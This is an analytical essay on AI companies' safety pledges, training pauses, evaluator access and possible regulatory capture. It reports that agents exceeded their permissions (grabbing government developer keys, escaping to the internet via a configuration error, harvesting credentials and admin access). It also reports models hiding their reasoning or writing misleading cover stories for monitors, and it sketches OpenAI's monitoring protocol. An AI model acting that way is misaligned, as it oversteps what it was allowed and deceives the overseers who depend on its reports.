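In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. It set up a "superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024 and the team disbanded, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. OpenAI said it was redistributing the work across the company.

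Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman responded to this complaint about the past by describing what OpenAI had to do next. They said it had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model, and that it was fine if this delayed releases.

OpenAI's promise was smaller and less specific than the 20% figure suggests. The 20% applied to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so if the company's total later grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2% of it. OpenAI also didn't say how much the team would get each year, so it could argue until mid-2027 that it still had time to deliver. Leike's complaint is good evidence that the team wasn't getting what it needed, but it doesn't show how much computing power the team got.

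### Astra and the pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's promise about "Critical" models was tested in August 2026. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule this out for Astra, a model still in development that had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would expand its safety tests and pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

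Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had also paused one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It now monitored all use of Astra with tools, starting with detectors that check the model's internal activity as it produces each token. After the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they don't, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers.

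By this account, OpenAI did what its framework required and, like Anthropic in 2025, acted without waiting for proof of the risk. Outsiders have little way to check this account. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so either it finished the safeguards quickly or further tests eased its concerns. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

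OpenAI stopped again on 25 September, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. On the Department of Education's site, agents had found developer keys for accessing government data, though they collected only public information. Agents had also taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being instructed to. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) gives a more recent incident as the trigger, in which a research model used a configuration error that month to get limited internet access.

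OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it did so about four weeks later. That is a long delay for a company in a close race. But because the condition depended on OpenAI's own confidence, nobody else could tell whether it resumed too early or too late.

Anthropic had made a similar decision in August, after Claude models took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing some new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. This is better than waiting until executives feel confident, particularly if the company publishes the criteria.

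### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The main reasons were to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to a passage quoted in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and Lotz reports that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. A six-week delay would use up nearly half the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest competitor.

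A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could know that the delay wasn't "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and already planned to spend its computing power on the later stages of training, in which case the delay would be a much smaller sacrifice than it seems. Another reader replied that a fake delay would probably provoke a whistleblower, since Amodei had announced it so publicly. That is some reassurance, but it depends on employees who know the training schedule and are willing to risk their jobs.

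Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the record is mixed. In his view, the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and sometimes circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

### Outsiders with an employee's access

Embedded evaluators could answer some of these doubts. Six days after Amodei promised to admit them, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

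In October Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. The rule is sensible, but evaluators still need funding, and Anthropic had conceded in September that there was no settled way to provide it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement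 on the central points, and METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In September, Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which calls for less, and did not mention the September promise. It called them a first phase, so it may still deliver the rest.

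### Worried employees

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. In tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared executives would choose profits over safety.

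OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei's essay confirmed part of the story by disclosing the pretraining delay and a later release schedule for frontier models.

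The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a large minority or most of the staff. The report also doesn't show that either company has broken a promise. A company that withholds a model it can't make safe is doing what it should under a frontier safety framework. But the employees are also concerned about what happens before release, which the published rules cover less thoroughly.

### Exact promises and vague ones

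Six promises are specific enough to compare:

| Promise | What the company left open | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: level 3 safeguards unless it can rule out the threshold | How to decide when a model is clearly below it | Kept, after the company narrowed the security standard |
| OpenAI: safeguards during development at "Critical" | How much protection is sufficient | Kept, by OpenAI's account |
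| Anthropic: pause if it can't provide the next level's safeguards | Most of what level 4 and above would require | Rewritten before it applied |
| OpenAI: 20% of its 2023 computing power for superalignment | Any yearly amount | Team disbanded in less than a year |
| Anthropic: embedded evaluators | What they may publish | Begun, with heavy redactions |
| OpenAI: embedded evaluators | When full access would begin | Begun, with less access than Altman pledged, according to Mowshowitz |

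Exact wording makes it easier to see when a company misses a commitment. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had completed a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. The company judged the delay posed minimal risk, and then extended the interval between tests to six months, saying this would avoid rushed tests. A number alone isn't enough, though, as OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute showed.

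In both cases where a promise about thresholds held, the company acted without being sure the threshold had been crossed, and it already knew roughly how to build the safeguards. Neither promise was especially precise about the danger. Companies tend to write detailed promises about protections they nearly have and leave the harder ones unspecified, so detailed promises would be kept more often even if the detail itself had no effect.

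Cost doesn't fully explain when companies keep their commitments either. OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's six-week delay were expensive if the companies described them accurately, and Anthropic's policy left it free to continue, whereas the safeguards for Opus 4 were fairly cheap and fit the cynical view that companies keep promises when it suits them. Both companies were under heavy public pressure by the time of the pause and the delay, though, and a company that slows down voluntarily can reverse that decision.

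Six promises from two companies are too few to support a general rule, and judging one or two of them differently would change the overall finding. Nearly all the information about dates, costs and motives also comes from the company that made the promise. METR's team may be well placed to check whether Anthropic's pretraining stays on hold until January, but Anthropic could redact the details.

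## Are the companies' warnings self-serving?

Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned share sale on 26 October 2026, six weeks after Amodei had called for slower AI development. OpenAI had submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Both companies were warning the public about their technology while preparing to sell shares, so it was natural to ask whether the warnings were meant to help sell them.

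In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from late September, experts, analysts and former government evaluators said the companies appeared to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of unproven threats put the industry in a more comfortable position than talk of surveillance, data centres or war. She pointed out that military AI systems "are already used to kill people". Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

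Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the companies were trying to please investors. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), he added that the largest companies can build a "moat" against smaller competitors by presenting themselves as the safest choice.

These people know the industry, but they were inferring motives from the outside, and they were making at least three different accusations. Each one predicts something that sincere concern does not:

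| Charge | What companies would do if it were true | What they would do if they were sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings advertise the product's power | Stress impressive dangers and keep quiet about embarrassing ones | Also disclose faults that put customers off |
| Warnings win rules that only large firms can afford | Want the rules to cover small firms too | Accept exemptions for firms that can't build dangerous models |
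| Warnings let companies write their own standards | Prefer voluntary codes, and want federal law to override the states and limit lawsuits | Accept a regulator that can refuse them |

A law that required a lot of expensive paperwork but never stopped a release would suit both a company that wants to burden its rivals and one that wants freedom for itself.

### Impressive dangers and embarrassing ones

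A company that calls its model dangerously good at hacking is also telling customers that the model is good at programming. Amodei has never hidden that caution can help sales. In September he wrote that Anthropic wanted "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", and acknowledged that people accused the company of hype and regulatory capture. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market.

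The warnings grew louder shortly before a share sale, but also shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so their timing is weak evidence of whether they are self-serving.

To judge whether the warnings are self-serving, it is more useful to look at which dangers the companies admit to. A model that finds flaws in every major operating system sounds impressive, but one that gets into a stranger's computer during a test sounds like a liability to a customer about to give it a password. Anthropic described a case of the second kind in its prospectus, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information.

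Admissions like this are evidence against the charge that the warnings are advertising, though they would be stronger evidence if companies always made them voluntarily. OpenAI could hardly have concealed a break-in that the victim had noticed, and securities law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks.

### What Anthropic told investors

Before an American company first sells shares to the public, it files a form called an S-1. If the form contains false information about something important, or omits important information it should have included, investors can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A chief executive's essay carries much less legal risk, so comparing the essay with the S-1 is a reasonable test of whether the company stands by its public warnings.

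*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quote many of the relevant passages. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a close and rather critical reading.

| Subject | In public | In the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25% | "Concerns have been raised", inside Anthropic and elsewhere, that AI without proper safeguards could pose existential risks |
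| Supervising models | Amodei says a model may recognise that it is being tested | Models are getting better at concealing their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline" |
| AI that improves itself | Amodei wants a legal speed limit | It is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to rivals without it, by Mowshowitz's reading |
| Slowing down | Amodei says the industry must do it | Anthropic won't do it alone, also by Mowshowitz's reading |

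Anthropic therefore didn't deny to investors the dangers it warned the public about. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But the tone is milder. Mowshowitz complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and concludes that it is "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

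If Anthropic were using warnings of catastrophe to excite investors, its prospectus would be an obvious place to do it. The prospectus's restraint weakens the charge that the warnings are advertising to investors, but it raises the suspicion that the company deliberately sounds more alarmed to legislators than to investors. Cautious lawyers could also explain the difference in tone.

The existential warning is also weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. Investors rarely sue a company for listing a risk that never materialises, so a prospectus is more likely to expose a company that hides a danger than one that exaggerates it. Anthropic could hardly have left the subject out anyway, because in September one of its employees had publicly put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, as Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported.

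The length of the warnings is even weaker evidence of the companies' motives. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, but much of it concerns ordinary matters such as computing contracts. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

The passages on self-improving AI are the most awkward for Amodei. He can answer that they show why the law has to bind everyone, since a company that stopped alone would lose. This answer is consistent with his essays, but a company with no intention of stopping would also give it.

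### Sacks's argument about fixed costs

Sacks called Amodei's November plan for legislation obvious regulatory capture. In a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he wrote, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb." He thought this was particularly true when a lab sells a single family of models, and that the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

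Suppose, for example, that every model needs $1 million of testing. A lab that earns $10 billion from one model family could easily afford this. A firm that builds a small model for each of 40 customers, at $500,000 per model, would earn $20 million but owe $40 million for testing.

The problem disappears if the law exempts the 40 small models. The $500 million revenue thresholds in California and New York would exempt the firm from the main duties. The computing threshold in Amodei's June proposal probably would too, unless it also counted the computing used to train a larger model that the firm had built on. Amodei says Anthropic has pushed for such exemptions, which a company trying to burden start-ups with paperwork would oppose.

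Lawfare points out that start-ups dispute whether revenue thresholds spare them. Their objection is plausible, because a large customer may require the same paperwork from an exempt supplier that the law requires from a large one. VandeHei and Allen raise the opposite worry, that small models people can download and alter may be dangerous too. A generous exemption answers Sacks's objection but leaves those models uncovered.

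Sacks's argument is also stronger for a company just above the threshold. A compliance programme costing $20 million a year would take 4% of the revenue of a company with $500 million in annual sales. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate the programme would take about 0.03% of its annual revenue. The law could therefore exempt every start-up and still protect Anthropic from its next serious challenger. Legislators could reduce this advantage by making the duties grow with revenue or by paying for some of the testing.

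Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the rules it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors". A prospectus lists nearly everything that might go wrong, so this statement is weak evidence that the company expects to lose money from regulation. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to continue its advocacy even though doing so might lead to investigations or worse treatment in government contracts.

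### Who writes the standards

People who study regulatory capture often worry about the opposite of what Sacks describes. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. They mainly feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about. The interviews record what experts believe about company influence, but don't measure how much it changed any law.

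Amodei opposes weaker liability and broad federal preemption, which would stop states from passing their own AI laws. If he wanted companies to write their own standards, as critics charge, one would expect him to support both. Mowshowitz quotes him pointing out that he also fought preemption in 2025, when its supporters offered no federal law to replace the state laws they wanted to block.

Anthropic's record on particular bills is more mixed. It asked for changes to SB 1047 in July 2024, and after legislators made many of them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Lansing nonetheless describes Anthropic as having publicly opposed the bill, and contrasts this with its endorsement of the much weaker SB 53. One change Anthropic wanted to SB 1047 was a limit on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, which fits the charge better than Amodei's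 2026 proposals do. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047.

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly promoting its own bill in Congress. Lansing says the bill would let the government block a model if there were an imminent risk that it would kill more than 50 people, and takes this as a sign that the company wants to keep regulation in its own hands. But companies often draft bills, and California's law also uses a threshold of 50 deaths. The word "imminent" is more troubling, because officials would struggle to prove before a release that a risk was imminent. In June, Amodei had publicly asked for a power to block models whose risks were merely unacceptable.

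### Lobbying and election money

Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in Washington in 2025, and Microsoft, Meta and Google led the spending, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) found that Google's parent company, Alphabet, employed 88 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026 and Meta employed 86. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that warn most loudly, spend less, but their budgets are growing quickly. Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, both records, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

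Disclosure forms list the subjects that lobbyists raised, but not what they asked for. Anthropic's subjects that quarter included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Export controls are an example of mixed motives, because keeping advanced chips from China may make the world safer and would certainly hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

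Election spending reveals more about what donors want. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours lighter AI regulation, started in August 2025 with $100 million in backing, according to Fortune (2025). It says it wants a "national framework" for AI, which NOTUS calls an industry euphemism for blocking state laws. Its main opponent is Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety. Sludge (2026) and *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unofficial tracker, list the largest donors.

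| Donor | Money | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | $50 million | Leading the Future |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| Anthropic | $20 million | Public First Action |
| Meta | $65 million, in two committees that had yet to spend it | Its own political committees |

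The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act and then ran for Congress. Groups that favour AI safety, including Public First Action, spent $19 million to support him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million to oppose him, according to Fortune (2026). He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who promised not to take cues from either side.

The gap between public statements and political spending is widest at OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped pay for a campaign against the legislator who wrote a frontier safety law, and seven months later he proposed binding limits on superintelligence. The donations were personal, and he had made them by April, before the Hugging Face break-in, so he may have changed his mind since then. His next donations and the laws that Leading the Future supports in 2027 will be better evidence of whether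 he supports such limits.

Anthropic's donations match its public statements more closely, which makes it unlikely that the company calls for regulation while secretly working to prevent it. But a company that wanted rules to handicap its rivals would also spend money to get them, so the donations don't show whether Anthropic is sincerely concerned or seeking regulatory capture.

### Revenue given up

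Amodei claims that Anthropic gives up revenue for its mission. This is hard to check when the sacrifice is a delay in training, but easier in the case of the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

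The government imposed this cost in public, so the evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic's own account. It also partly counters Shoker's criticism, since she thought the industry preferred to avoid subjects such as surveillance and war. But the evidence concerns uses of AI that are possible now, and a company that sincerely refuses to build autonomous weapons can still exaggerate the danger of superintelligence.

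### Motive in OpenAI's language

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, combined close reading of the company's public documents with software that tracks topics over time. Safety and risk dominated the documents, which made little use of the frameworks and vocabulary that academics and campaigners use to discuss ethics.

This is useful evidence about emphasis, and it fits the complaint that companies prefer to discuss some harms over others, but it can't show why. A company that feared losing control of its models would write a great deal about safety, and so would one that wanted to change the subject from discrimination. Several people may also have edited a document for different reasons. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only in the passive voice, but that doesn't show motive either, because lawyers write about almost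 everything that way.

### When an interested party is right

AI companies may profit from warning about the risks of AI, but their warnings may still be true. A sensible reader would examine the evidence and look for an assessment from someone independent of the company.

Self-interest makes a warning less informative. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger is real. An independent scientist would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The scientist's warning should raise the legislator's estimate to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. Now suppose a company would also warn 90% of the time if the danger were real, but 60% of the time if it weren't, because alarm is good for business. Its warning should raise the estimate only to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%.

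Even so, a profitable warning raises the estimate of how likely the danger is. It would lower the estimate only if the company were more inclined to warn about imaginary dangers than real ones. Legislators also have evidence that doesn't rest on the companies' word alone. Outside investigators read the agents' messages from the Hugging Face break-in. Britain's AI Security Institute runs its own hacking tests, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates some of the companies' models.

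A company's motives matter more when it proposes a remedy than when it describes a danger, because there are usually several ways to reduce a risk and the company knows best which would cost it least. Amodei may have suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days because a careful review takes that long, or because Anthropic could afford it more easily than a cap on computing power. Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Before Congress settles on a waiting period or a revenue threshold, it could ask start-ups, competitors and independent testers what each version would cost and how much it would reduce the risk, and publish their answers alongside Anthropic's.
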